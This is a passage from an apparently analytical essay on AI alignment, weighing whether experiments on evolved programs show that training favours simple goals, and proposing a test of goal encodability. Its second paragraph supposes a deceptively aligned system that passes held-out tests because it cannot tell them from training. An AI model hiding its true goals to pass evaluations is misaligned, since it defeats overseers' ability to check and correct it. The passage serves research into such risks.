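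There are stronger reasons for caution in applying results on evolved programs to AI training. The experiments mostly penalized length explicitly, counting nodes or instructions in a language the user had chosen, whereas the claims about AI concern an implicit bias and a measure of simplicity that nobody has specified. A program's length depends on its language, so results in one language can't show which goals are short in a network. Training may also miss the shortest solution, as it did with transformers on the parity task.

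Goals also lack the clear right answers that made the experiments on programs possible. A sorting program either sorts a new list or doesn't, so researchers can use a held-out test to find short programs that only passed the original tests. A deceptively aligned system would also pass the held-out test if it couldn't tell the test from training. None of the evolved programs had to recognize that someone was testing it. Carlsmith notes that preferring simple explanations may work because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but that this gives no similar reason for preferring simple goals.

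A closer test would use two goals that fit the same training data and change which one is easier for the network to encode. Researchers could teach some networks the concept behind one goal and other networks the concept behind the other, then train both groups identically. If each group tended to adopt the goal whose concept it already had, that would support the claim that training favors goals that are easy to encode, provided the researchers could rule out mere familiarity as the cause. They would still have to measure whether a goal such as honesty is harder for an advanced system to encode than the alternatives.
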